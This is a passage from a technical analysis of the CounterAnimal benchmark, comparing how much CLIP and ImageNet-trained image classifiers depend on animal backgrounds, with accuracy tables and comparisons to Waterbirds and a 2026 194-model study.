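These experiments make the explanation behind CounterAnimal more credible, but they do not test it, because a pasted object is not a background. Qu and Xie also shortened each class name to its last word, so "King Charles spaniel" became "spaniel". By the same rule, polar bears and brown bears both become "bear", and CounterAnimal's snakes all become "snake", so these PMI values cannot show what is specific to the polar bear.

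Choosing animal photographs by PMI would remove the main objection to CounterAnimal, since the photographs would not be selected using any model's errors. A fair comparison between CLIP and ImageNet-trained models would also require background counts for ImageNet's training photographs. The most informative animals would be those with opposite background correlations in LAION and ImageNet.

### Access to LAION since 2023

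The count by Wang and colleagues has become difficult to repeat. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained links to suspected images of child sexual abuse. LAION withdrew the collection and, according to 404 Media, LAION-400M as well. Tech Policy Press reported that several websites for exploring the data closed their tools within two weeks. Willison's *Exploring the training data behind Stable Diffusion* lists one such tool, a keyword search over the captions of 12 million LAION images, as unavailable since 20 December 2023.

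The search site Have I Been Trained lasted longer. Hanson could still use it to search LAION-5B by text in July 2024 (*Have You Been Scraped?*, 2024). By April 2026, *Spawning Do Not Train Registry*, an entry in a small catalogue of data-licensing projects, described the site as under maintenance.

LAION (2024) reissued the collection that August as Re-LAION-5B, with 5.5 billion pairs. Safety filtering removed about 1% of the original pairs from one version and 3% from a stricter one, which should make little difference to counts of animals. The new release can be downloaded but has no search page. Downloading the stricter version's 2.1 billion English entries requires logging in and agreeing to share contact details.

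Researchers can count words in captions without a search tool because the download includes the text. Counting backgrounds takes more work because researchers have to download the pictures themselves. LAION's *Questions, answered* explains that the collections contain links and alt-texts but no images. To redo the polar bear count, researchers could select the captions that mention polar bears, download the pictures from a random sample of the links and label the backgrounds. Some of the links will be dead by now, and if pictures from certain kinds of website disappear faster than others, even a random sample will differ somewhat from the images CLIP was trained on.

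## Accuracy of CLIP and ImageNet-trained models on CounterAnimal

The selecting model's errors decided CounterAnimal's easy and hard groups, so its 30-point drop is partly due to how the groups were chosen. The results of other models are more informative. Wang and colleagues tested 27 more CLIP models and 15 classifiers trained on ImageNet, and all were less accurate on the hard group than on the easy one. The table shows some of the results, in percent.

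| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (selecting model) | LAION-400M | 67.13 | 36.95 | 30.18 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.18 | 53.18 | 20.00 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 73.08 | 56.56 | 16.52 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | DFN-2B | 85.03 | 70.61 | 14.42 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 85.38 | 70.28 | 15.10 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.29 | 79.90 | 9.39 |
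| CLIP ViT-H/14, 384 pixels | DFN-5B | 90.23 | 83.67 | 6.56 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 59.56 | 39.24 | 20.31 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.44 | 66.07 | 15.37 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 84.97 | 74.98 | 9.99 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.12 | 81.47 | 7.65 |

The letters B, L, H, G and bigG in the vision transformers' names indicate size in ascending order, and the number after the slash is the patch width in pixels. DataComp-1B and the DFN collections contain web images and captions filtered more strictly than LAION's. DFN stands for data filtering network, a model trained to score image–text pairs. AlexNet (2012) and ConvNeXt-L (2022) are convolutional networks.

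### Models with the same image encoder

Wang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet-trained models are more robust than CLIP to the shortcuts in CounterAnimal. This holds for all five encoder designs they tested with both kinds of training.

| Image encoder | Drop with CLIP training | Drop with ImageNet training |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.32 | 15.37 |
| ResNet-101 | 19.12 | 13.57 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 23.08 | 8.07 |
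| ViT-B/32 | 22.22 to 30.18 | 15.48 |
| ViT-B/16 | 14.42 to 20.94 | 9.99 |

The ranges cover CLIP models trained on different collections. Even the best of them drops more than its ImageNet-trained counterpart.

Among larger models, some CLIP models drop less than the ImageNet-trained one. The ImageNet-trained ViT-L/16 drops by 11.05 points. CLIP models of about the same size (ViT-L/14) drop by 15 to 18 points when trained on LAION or OpenAI's data, but by only 9.39 when trained on DataComp-1B and 10.22 when trained on DFN-2B. The two models trained on these filtered datasets also classify about 80% of the hard photographs correctly, compared with 72.69% for the ImageNet-trained ViT-L/16. That model is a weak baseline, though, since it does worse on both groups than the smaller ViT-B/16 trained on the same data.

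One CLIP model, the DFN-5B ViT-H/14 that takes pictures 384 pixels wide, beats ConvNeXt-L, the strongest ImageNet-trained model in the test. It has a smaller drop (6.56 points against 7.65) and is 2.2 points more accurate on the hard group. The difference in drops is small, and with about 130 hard photographs per animal, chance alone can shift an average over the 45 animals by about a point. Still, the result rules out the general claim that CLIP models drop more than ImageNet-trained ones, as does AlexNet's drop, which is larger than those of most of the CLIP models.

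### Accounting for accuracy on the easy group

The drop in accuracy from easy to hard photographs tends to shrink as models become more accurate, so part of the difference between CLIP and ImageNet-trained models could come from accuracy alone. Some models can be compared more directly because their accuracy on the easy photographs is nearly the same. The ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 and the DFN-2B CLIP ViT-B/16 both recognise 85% of the easy photographs, but the CLIP model scores 4.4 points lower on the hard ones. At 89% easy accuracy, ConvNeXt-L leads the DataComp ViT-L/14 by only 1.6 points on the hard photographs. At 73%, OpenAI's ViT-B/16 recognises 56.56% of the hard photographs, close to the 56.12% for VGG-11, an ImageNet-trained network from 2014, while the LAION-2B ViT-B/16 recognises 53.18%.

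Effective robustness extends this comparison to all the models. Wang and colleagues show it only in plots, but one can calculate it from their tables. For the 15 ImageNet-trained models, the best-fitting line on the logit scale is

logit(β) = 1.15 × logit(x) − 0.95

where x is the easy accuracy and β the predicted hard accuracy. All 15 models lie within about 2 points of this line. For the LAION-2B ViT-B/16, the line predicts a hard accuracy of 55.1%, so the model's effective robustness is 53.2 − 55.1 = −1.9 points.

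By this measure, 23 of the 28 CLIP models fall below the line, but most of those are close to it. The five ViT-B/32 models, which share their design with the model used for selection, average 6 points below the line, and the other 23 CLIP models average 1.7 points below. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 is 1.6 points above the line, although its accuracy drop is much larger than that of the ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16.

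The selection of photographs also puts CLIP at a disadvantage in this comparison. If other CLIP models share the strengths of the one used for selection, their easy accuracy is higher than it would be on a neutral set, so the line predicts a higher hard accuracy for them. The comparison favours CLIP on CounterAnimal-I, where the groups were selected using an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50.

### One caption or 80

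All CLIP results so far use the single caption that was also used for the selection. Averaging over 80 captions shrank the drops of most other CLIP models by 1 to 5 points, as it had for the model used in the selection, whose drop also became smaller. ImageNet-trained models don't use captions, so their results and the line stay the same. The table gives the effective robustness of some CLIP models, in points above or below that line.

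| CLIP model | One caption | 80 captions |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, LAION-400M | −9.9 | −3.0 |
| ViT-B/16, LAION-2B | −1.9 | +1.8 |
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | +1.6 | +0.4 |
| ViT-B/16, DFN-2B | −3.4 | +0.1 |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI | −4.3 | −2.0 |
| ViT-L/14, DataComp-1B | −1.6 | −0.8 |
| ViT-H/14 at 384 pixels, DFN-5B | +0.5 | +1.2 |
| Median of 27 models | −2.2 | −0.5 |

(The median leaves out the ViT-bigG/14, because its row in the 80-caption results is identical to the one-caption row and is probably a copying error.)

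With 80 captions, CLIP's disadvantage nearly disappears after adjusting for accuracy on the easy group. The DFN-2B ViT-B/16, which was 4.4 points behind its ImageNet-trained counterpart on the hard group, is now 0.7 points behind. Wang and colleagues write that their main conclusion still holds with these captions, because ImageNet-trained models generally still have higher accuracy and smaller drops. That is true of the drops, but it is weak evidence that CLIP relies more on backgrounds.

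Changing the captions removes more than a fifth of the selecting model's drop, even though the image encoder and the photographs stay the same. At least that part of the drop therefore depends on how the text vectors represent the animals' names. In the toy example of the polar bear, changing the caption would correspond to using a text vector with a smaller number in the place for snow.

### Labelled examples and class names

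The comparison is unfair mainly because the ImageNet-trained models learned from about 1,300 labelled photographs of each class, while CLIP is given only the class names. The CLIP model used to select the test photographs scored 18% on minks in the grass, more likely because of the class name than because of the grass.

Poor class names lower CLIP's accuracy on both groups, and effective robustness is meant to correct for this. But they can also increase the influence of the background. If a photograph matches "mink" only slightly better than "otter", a small contribution from the water behind the animal can change the answer. A classifier trained on 1,300 photographs of minks can separate the two classes by a wider margin, so the same contribution doesn't change its answer. CLIP's accuracy could therefore drop more because it recognizes the animal less well, even if both models respond to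 water equally strongly.

*From What to How* (2025) provides some evidence that CLIP's difficulty lies partly in the class names. It examined more than 220 cases where parts of a CLIP model respond to the wrong thing. These include words with two meanings ("crane"), compound names ("Egyptian cat") and spurious features. In a test of how well a model's scores separate true pictures of a class from misleading ones, CLIP did better than linear classifiers on the spurious features but much worse on the ambiguous names.

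One could separate the two explanations for CLIP's drop in accuracy on CounterAnimal by keeping its image encoder fixed and replacing the text vectors with a linear classifier trained on ImageNet's labels. If the drop then shrank to that of an ImageNet-trained model, the names would have caused the difference, whereas an unchanged drop would point to the image encoder. No one seems to have published the results of this test for all 45 animals.

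Training CLIP on ImageNet's labels made it less robust on other test sets, as in the experiment by Radford and colleagues. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) reports that CLIP's effective robustness fell substantially after such training, on images grouped by how strongly they show the common spurious features of their class. Labels could still explain the smaller drops of ImageNet-trained models on CounterAnimal. A classifier trained on ImageNet can pick up ImageNet's own shortcuts, and tests built around ImageNet penalise exactly those. CounterAnimal was built around the shortcuts of a CLIP model, so labels might well help there.

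### Top-5 scoring and unbalanced averages

Top-5 scoring, which counts an answer as correct if the right name is among the model's five best matches, makes the drops smaller but doesn't change the general pattern. The selecting model's drop falls to 16.06 points, that of OpenAI's ViT-B/16 to 6.53, and that of the largest LAION-2B model to 2.29. So CLIP usually ranks the right animal near the top even on the hard background, and the background often affects which of a few similar names it ranks first.

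Top-5 accuracies are close to 100% and leave little room for a difference between the groups, so the smaller drops don't mean that the background matters less. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 makes 1.6 times as many errors on the hard group as on the easy one with ordinary scoring, and 2.2 times as many with top-5 scoring. For the largest LAION-2B model, the ratio falls from 1.9 to 1.5. Wang and colleagues give no top-5 results for ImageNet-trained models, so the two types of model can't be compared this way.

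Pooling all the photographs instead of averaging over animals makes every drop in accuracy larger. The drop rises from 9.99 to 15.35 points for the ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 and from 20.00 to 23.77 points for the LAION-2B CLIP model of the same design. The DFN-5B model at 384 pixels still has a slightly smaller drop than ConvNeXt-L, at 11.34 points against 12.33.

### Animals whose drop disappears

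If CounterAnimal reflected only the quirks of the CLIP model used to select its images, many animals should show no accuracy drop, or a gain, in other models. Wang and colleagues report results per animal for four other CLIP models. Two share the selecting model's training data, and two share its image encoder design. The table shows the drops for seven animals.

| Animal | Selecting model | ViT-B/16, LAION-400M | ViT-L/14, LAION-400M | ViT-B/32, LAION-2B | ViT-B/32, OpenAI |
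|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whiptail | 56.6 | 53.9 | 56.5 | 44.6 | 52.9 |
| Water snake | 67.7 | 68.6 | 37.2 | 55.6 | 64.3 |
| Polar bear | 26.7 | 20.1 | 9.1 | 19.7 | 16.4 |
| Sea lion | 40.3 | 14.8 | 0.5 | 23.0 | 22.5 |
| King snake | 10.0 | 10.5 | 19.1 | 12.1 | −0.4 |
| Hyena | 10.2 | 3.2 | 6.4 | 5.8 | −3.4 |
| Beaver | 17.5 | −9.3 | −2.7 | 3.8 | 0.8 |

The drop is negative in only four of the 180 combinations of 45 animals and four models: twice for the beaver, and once each for the hyena and the king snake. The polar bear's drop appears in every model but is much smaller in the ViT-L/14. For the whiptail, a lizard, the drop is at least 44 points in all five models. Its hard photographs show it in someone's hand, which changes its pose and distance from the camera as well as the background.

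Wang and colleagues suggest that for the hyena and the beaver, the selection may have overfitted to the model used to make it. No other model shows a clear drop for the beaver, and its two backgrounds were about equally common in the LAION search. The hyena's hard accuracies are all multiples of 2%, consistent with a group of only 50 photographs, so its small differences could easily be due to chance.

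The agreement between CLIP models is good evidence that the hard photographs are harder for CLIP in general, but it cannot show that a shortcut specific to web data is the reason, because there are no lists of drops by animal for ImageNet-trained models. *Spuriosity Rankings* found that, for its ImageNet-based groups, the gaps of individual classes correlate at 0.69 on average between pairs of quite different models. If ImageNet-trained models had their largest CounterAnimal drops on the same animals as CLIP, differences in pose or visibility and shortcuts common to both kinds of training data would become more likely explanations.

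### Larger models and more data

Among the models trained on LAION-2B, the drop shrinks from 20.00 points for the ViT-B/16 to 15.96 for the ViT-L/14 and 10.61 for the ViT-bigG/14. Wang and colleagues conclude that larger CLIP models are more robust. Hard accuracy does rise from 53% to 77%, which is a large practical gain. But the line for ImageNet-trained models predicts nearly the same reduction in the drop, from 18.1 points to 9.1, based only on the increase in easy accuracy. The ViT-B/16 is 1.9 points below the line and the ViT-bigG/14 is 1.5 points below it. So larger models recognise animals better on every background, but there is little sign that they depend less on the background than other models of equal accuracy.

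Adding data without stricter filtering has a smaller effect. Moving from LAION-400M to the much larger LAION-2B reduces the drop from 20.94 to 20.00 points for the ViT-B/16 and from 17.59 to 15.96 for the ViT-L/14. OpenAI's models do better than both with only 400 million pairs. Training for longer on the same data also helps a little. The LAION-2B ViT-G/14 that processed 34 billion examples (counting repeats) has a drop of 13.49 points, compared with 15.26 for a version that processed 12 billion.

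Drops can be misleading for models trained on very small datasets. A ViT-B/32 trained on a 14-million-pair subset of DataComp has a drop of 14.26 points, compared with 22.22 points for the same design trained on the full collection, but it recognises only 26% of the easy photographs and 12% of the hard ones. With 1.4 million pairs, the drop is 0.01 points because the model recognises almost nothing.

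Filtering has the clearest benefit. For the ViT-L/14, replacing LAION-2B with DataComp-1B or DFN-2B raises hard accuracy from 66% to about 80% and lowers the drop from 16 points to 9 or 10. As with size, most of this gain is in general accuracy. With one caption, the three models are 2.9, 1.6 and 3.6 points below the line. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) found similarly broad benefits on other tests. For a ViT-B/16, DFN-2B was 6 points better than LAION-2B in ordinary classification, on a test of robustness to colour and on a test of 3D robustness. Filtering may help on all of these tests by removing captions that don't fit their pictures, without making snow any less common behind polar bears in the training data.

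### The 2026 study of 194 models

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) is a much larger comparison, which tests 194 public CLIP-like models on three datasets other than CounterAnimal. Its results seem at first to contradict the findings on size and data. ImageNet measures general accuracy. CelebA tests whether a model recognises blonde hair regardless of gender. UrbanCars tests whether it can tell typical city cars from country cars when the background and a second object, such as a cow or a traffic light, may suggest the wrong answer. Its images are composites of cut-out cars, objects and backgrounds.

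For CelebA and UrbanCars, the score is worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. UrbanCars has eight groups, one for each combination of two car types, two backgrounds and two types of second object. The table gives the rank correlation of each score with model size and with training set size.

| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
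|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differ only in size. In 26 such comparisons, the larger model scored on average 2.6 points higher on ImageNet but 4.2 points lower on UrbanCars. So on UrbanCars, more data seems to help but larger models don't, which is the opposite of what Wang and colleagues found.

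One reason for the disagreement is how unstable the UrbanCars score is. Both papers include four sizes of CLIP model trained on LAION-2B:

| Model | CounterAnimal, hard group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 66.3 | 72.8 |
| ViT-H/14 | 73.1 | 48.8 |
| ViT-G/14 | 73.3 | 70.0 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 77.0 | 78.4 |

The UrbanCars score falls by 24 points at the second size and then recovers. UrbanCars has only two possible answers, so a model with a slight bias towards "country car" can fail on a whole group of city cars, and the worst-group score then mainly reflects that bias. CounterAnimal's average over 45 animals is much steadier.

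The two studies agree better on backgrounds alone, since larger models also tend to do better on UrbanCars pictures in which only the background conflicts with the car. For these pictures, Sarridis and colleagues report a correlation of 0.49 between model size and accuracy, almost the same as when nothing conflicts (0.52). The correlation falls to 0.25 when only the second object conflicts and to 0.16 when both do.

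Data quantity also seems to matter less than the overall correlation suggests. Models trained on LAION-400M average 60.3% on UrbanCars and those trained on LAION-2B average 62.2%, a small gain like the one on CounterAnimal. Much of that correlation probably comes from a few tiny collections, such as one of 13 million pairs whose models reach only 3.8% on ImageNet. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) found that going from 10 to 100 billion examples did not weaken a model's associations between gender and occupation. These associations are a different kind of correlation, but the larger sample of the web still contained them.

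Sarridis and colleagues report that filtering training data improves results on UrbanCars by up to 25 points. This figure compares the average for DFNDR-2B, a heavily curated collection (78.7%), with the average for a web crawl of similar size (54.1%), but the models trained on the two also differ in design. The averages for the filtered DataComp-1B and for CommonPool-1B, an unfiltered collection of the same size, are both 62.0%. The benefits of filtering are therefore less consistent than the 25-point figure suggests.

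Finer detail helps in both studies. Increasing the patch size from 16 to 32 pixels lowers the UrbanCars score by 6.8 points on average and increases the CounterAnimal drop by 4 to 9 points, depending on the training data. It also increases the CounterAnimal drop of the ImageNet-trained ViT-B by 5.5 points, so the effect is not specific to CLIP. Higher image resolution raises the UrbanCars score by 3.4 points on average and reduces the CounterAnimal drop of the DFN-5B ViT-H/14 from 9.42 to 6.56 points. Perhaps a model relies less on the background when it receives more detail of the animal.

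### Multimodal and newer models

In the test with 20 names per animal, Wang and colleagues measured MiniGPT-4's accuracy at 47.99% on the easy group and 39.73% on the hard group, a drop of 8.26 points. LLaVA-1.5 scored 40.06% and 30.09%, a drop of 9.97 points. The paper mistakenly prints these scores next to CLIP results from the test with 1,000 names, but its appendix has the CLIP results for 20 names. The mistake makes little difference, since OpenAI's ViT-L/14 drops 14.26 points with 20 names, from 86.38% to 72.12%, and 15.10 points with 1,000.

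It is hard to tell whether the two multimodal models' smaller drops mean that they rely less on backgrounds. LLaVA-1.5 loses a quarter of its correct answers on the hard group, while OpenAI's ViT-L/14 loses a sixth. But on the logit scale, LLaVA's loss is only half as large as ViT-L/14's. LLaVA's low accuracy also depends on how the question is asked. Accuracy fell when Wang and colleagues asked for a detailed description instead of the main object, and it fell severely when they asked about each animal name in turn, because the models tended to report animals that weren't there.

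The only newer scores for the two groups seem to come from *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025), in which Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues mostly reran the same CLIP models. They found a drop of 15.0 points for OpenAI's ViT-L/14, in line with the original result. They also tested AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that accepts a mask marking the object of interest. It scored 79.0% and 62.0% with a mask that covered the whole picture and so gave no information about where the animal was.

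For the DFN-5B ViT-H/14, Rubinstein and colleagues report a drop of around 6 points, compared with 9.42 in the original paper. Neither paper explains the difference. The rerun used a version of the model with the QuickGELU activation function. If Wang and colleagues loaded the same weights with a different activation function, they would have underestimated this model.

There seem to be no published accuracies on the easy and hard photographs for newer image encoders such as SigLIP 2, or for multimodal models released after LLaVA-1.5. Recent papers use the photographs for other purposes. *SwordBench* (2026) tests whether removing background information from the vectors of CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2 makes classification depend less on the background. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) trains models to tell two similar animals apart, such as ptarmigans and prairie chickens, when each appears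 on only one background during training. Its scores are not comparable with scores for choosing among 1,000 names without such training.

Newer multimodal models still respond to context in other tests. *SpurLens* (2025) looked for objects whose presence changes how well a model recognises something else. The largest gap in recognising vases was 33.0 points for GPT-4o-mini (between pictures with and without leaves) and 27.3 points for Qwen2-VL. These are the highest values from a search over many possible cues, so they are a poor guide to the typical effect. A leaf beside a vase is also not a background in CounterAnimal's sense.

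## Comparison with Waterbirds and with photos chosen by an ImageNet model

On CounterAnimal, CLIP models mostly have larger accuracy drops than ImageNet-trained models, but the photographs it compares were chosen using a CLIP model's errors. Two other tests help to judge how much this choice matters. Waterbirds, an older test with birds pasted onto land or water, does not use a model to choose pictures. CounterAnimal-I repeats the CounterAnimal procedure using the errors of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50.

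### Birds pasted onto land and water

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues cut birds out of CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, and pasted them onto scenes from another collection, Places. Each picture is labelled either "waterbird" or "landbird". The water backgrounds are oceans and lakes, and the land backgrounds are forests and bamboo forests. The training set has 4,795 pictures.

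| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

Both types of bird are on their usual background in 95% of the training pictures, so a classifier that looked only at the background would be right on 95% of them. The test set removes this advantage by showing each type of bird equally often on both backgrounds, as *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) explains. The same classifier would score 100% in the two groups where the birds are on their usual background and 0% in the other two.

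The main score on Waterbirds, as on UrbanCars, is worst-group accuracy. Papers usually add an average, but it weights the groups by their size in the training set, where the two unusual combinations of bird and background make up 5% of the pictures. Yang and colleagues found that OpenAI's ViT-L/14 for 336-pixel images recognised only 34.0% of waterbirds on land, yet its weighted average was 88.5%.

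### Scores for CLIP and ImageNet-pretrained models

Published scores are hard to compare because the models differ in how much they were trained on Waterbirds. Zero-shot CLIP isn't trained on it at all, but an ImageNet classifier has no "waterbird" class, so researchers normally train it further on the biased pictures. All the methods that *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness* (2022) compares on Waterbirds start from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. The table takes its ResNet-50 scores from Sagawa and colleagues and its CLIP scores from Yang and colleagues.

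| Model | Training on Waterbirds | Worst group | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | none | 44.9% | 90.8% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | none | 34.0% | 88.5% |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | ordinary | 54.4% | 93.5% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | ordinary | 58.1% | 96.8% |
| ImageNet ResNet-50 | ordinary, until it fits the training set | 60.0% | 97.3% |
| ImageNet ResNet-50 | ordinary, stopped early | 6.7% | 93.8% |
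| CLIP ResNet-50 | group DRO | 73.7% | 83.3% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | group DRO | 90.8% | 94.1% |
| ImageNet ResNet-50 | group DRO, stopped early | 86.0% | 93.2% |

Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) minimises the error of the worst group, whereas ordinary training minimises the average error. It requires knowing the background of every training picture. Yang and colleagues kept CLIP's encoders fixed and trained only the projection layers that produce the final vectors, while Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned the ResNet-50.

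Early stopping has such different effects because the network learns the majority groups first. After brief ordinary training, the ResNet-50 gets only 7.1% of its worst group right, even among the training pictures. If training continues, it also memorises the 56 waterbirds on land, and some of what it learns from them carries over to new pictures. The ImageNet pretraining is the same in both cases, so a single Waterbirds score is little evidence of how much an ImageNet-trained model relied on backgrounds before training on Waterbirds.

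Zero-shot scores vary too. *Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Contrastive Models through Visual Representations* (2024) reports worst-group accuracies of 35.7% for a CLIP vision transformer and 36.1% for a CLIP ResNet. Training on Waterbirds raised them to 72.3% and 61.4%. Ranasinghe, McKinzie and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, gave the models three labels instead of two. A CLIP model they trained themselves recognised 80.2% of waterbirds on water but 48.1% on land, and they report similar trends for OpenAI's CLIP.

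Ranasinghe and colleagues also trained a modified CLIP called CLIPpy, which lost only 2.0 points on waterbirds and 4.1 on landbirds when the background changed. Its image encoder starts from a network trained on ImageNet without labels, and it builds the image vector from the maximum of each feature over all positions in the picture. So a model that learns from images and captions can depend less on the background than ordinary CLIP does on this test.

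### Label bias in the worst-group score

A low worst-group score can also come from a bias toward one of the two labels, as Yang and colleagues' results for all four groups illustrate.

| Zero-shot CLIP model | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 93.4% | 44.9% | 59.0% | 91.6% |
| ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | 99.3% | 90.2% | 34.0% | 55.6% |

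The ViT-L/14 often classifies waterbirds as landbirds, even when they are on water. Its worst-group accuracy, the standard score, is 11 points lower than the ResNet-50's. But changing the background lowers its accuracy by only 9 points on landbirds and 22 on waterbirds, compared with 49 and 33 for the ResNet-50, so by this measure the background influences the ViT-L/14 less.

The Waterbirds labels also name the backgrounds. A picture of a lake could match the caption "a photo of a waterbird" better because of the word "water". The same doubt applies to the label "ice bear" in CounterAnimal, but in Waterbirds it applies to every picture.

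### Whether CounterAnimal reverses the Waterbirds ranking

The Waterbirds scores do not establish that CLIP does better there than ImageNet-trained models, so they do not show that CounterAnimal reverses the ranking. Zero-shot CLIP scores 34% to 45% on Waterbirds. This is below the 60.0% of the fully trained ResNet-50 but far above the 6.7% that the same network scored when Sagawa and colleagues stopped its training early. When both kinds of model are trained on Waterbirds in the ordinary way, CLIP ResNets score 54% to 61%, close to the ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50.

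Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024) come closest to a side-by-side comparison in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*. They regenerated the Waterbirds pictures, leaving out background scenes that already contained birds. In the table, DeiT, MaxViT and Swin are vision transformers trained on ImageNet's labels. DINOv2 learned from 142 million images without labels or captions.

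| Model | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land | Landbird on water | Landbird on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 92.0% | 50.7% | 53.4% | 94.8% |
| DeiT | 98.5% | 73.3% | 78.7% | 99.1% |
| MaxViT | 95.9% | 79.6% | 77.7% | 97.0% |
| Swin | 98.9% | 83.4% | 89.3% | 99.4% |
| DINOv2 | 99.4% | 96.7% | 97.1% | 100.0% |

CLIP has the largest drops here, which agrees with the results on CounterAnimal. But Balasubramanian and colleagues don't explain how they used the models without a text encoder to assign one of the two labels to each photo. If those models were trained on labelled birds and CLIP was not, that training could account for much of their lead over CLIP.

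Balasubramanian and colleagues also tested whether the background causes these errors. In each model, they picked ten internal components that respond to location but not to birds, and replaced each component's output with its average over the dataset. CLIP's worst-group accuracy rose from 50.7% to 74.4%, while its accuracy on waterbirds on water fell from 92.0% to 81.4%. DeiT's worst-group accuracy rose less, from 73.3% to 81.5%. Location information therefore improves CLIP's accuracy when the background matches the bird but lowers it otherwise.

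A fairer comparison would train the same simple classifier on each fixed image encoder, with equal numbers of birds on both backgrounds. *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023) also trains classifiers on fixed encoders, but its three models do not include CLIP. It cautions that different methods of fitting the same linear classifier can give very different worst-group accuracies, so every model would need the same fitting method.

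Wang and colleagues report no Waterbirds scores and contrast their result mainly with the ImageNet variants, such as ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-Sketch. CLIP has a clear lead on those variants by the usual measure of effective robustness, although Shi and colleagues found that the lead depends on which easier test set is chosen. The CounterAnimal result therefore contradicts the general belief that CLIP is more robust. In the paper's checklist, Wang and colleagues say only that CLIP may not rely less on spurious features than ImageNet models do. In the abstract, they make the stronger claim that CounterAnimal's spurious features have limited influence on ImageNet models, which is hard to reconcile with those models' average drop of 14 points.

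### Other differences between Waterbirds and CounterAnimal

| | Waterbirds | CounterAnimal |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures | cut-out birds on separate scenes | natural wildlife photographs |
| Possible labels | 2 | 1,000 |
| Backgrounds | land and water for every bird | a different pair for each animal |
| Choice of groups | fixed in advance | errors of one CLIP model |
| Training set | yes, with a 95% correlation | none |
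| Main score | accuracy in the worst of four groups | average accuracy drop over 45 animals |

Because Waterbirds pastes birds onto backgrounds, a bird's pose does not depend on the background, whereas the pose of CounterAnimal's flamingos does. But pasted birds may have visible edges, the wrong lighting or an implausible size, which could make a model rely less on the bird than it would in a real photograph.

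With two labels, the background matters only if it changes the model's answer from one broad category to the other, and the model never has to tell one species of gull from another. The background can also change which of several similar animals ranks first when there are 1,000 labels. A CLIP model could therefore do well on one test and badly on the other.

Waterbirds also has labeling errors, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) includes a version with corrected labels. In another of the paper's tests, a moderate change in the mix of species within the smallest group, waterbirds on land, noticeably lowered the worst-group accuracy of most methods. The training set has only 56 of these birds, so a model's score depends partly on which ones are included.

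*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* combines features of both tests. It trains models on photographs that show each animal against only one background. Its test set includes the swapped combinations and a random 20% of the matching photographs, held out from training. The pictures are natural and the training bias is known, but like fine-tuning on Waterbirds, the test mostly measures what a model learns from that bias.

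### Results on CounterAnimal-I

Wang and colleagues tested the same 28 CLIP models and 15 ImageNet-trained models on the groups chosen using the ResNet-50's errors. The table shows some of the results, in percent, alongside the drop on the original CounterAnimal.

| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop | Original drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (original selecting model) | LAION-400M | 57.32 | 37.61 | 19.71 | 30.18 |
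| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 73.71 | 53.22 | 20.49 | 20.94 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 68.66 | 52.13 | 16.53 | 20.00 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | OpenAI | 60.90 | 42.56 | 18.34 | 23.32 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 88.87 | 77.06 | 11.82 | 9.39 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14, 384 pixels | DFN-5B | 92.55 | 83.19 | 9.36 | 6.56 |
| ResNet-50 (new selecting model) | ImageNet | 80.71 | 52.97 | 27.74 | 15.37 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 59.27 | 31.87 | 27.40 | 20.31 |
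| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 78.27 | 55.42 | 22.85 | 15.48 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.06 | 66.64 | 18.42 | 9.99 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.88 | 77.21 | 12.67 | 7.65 |

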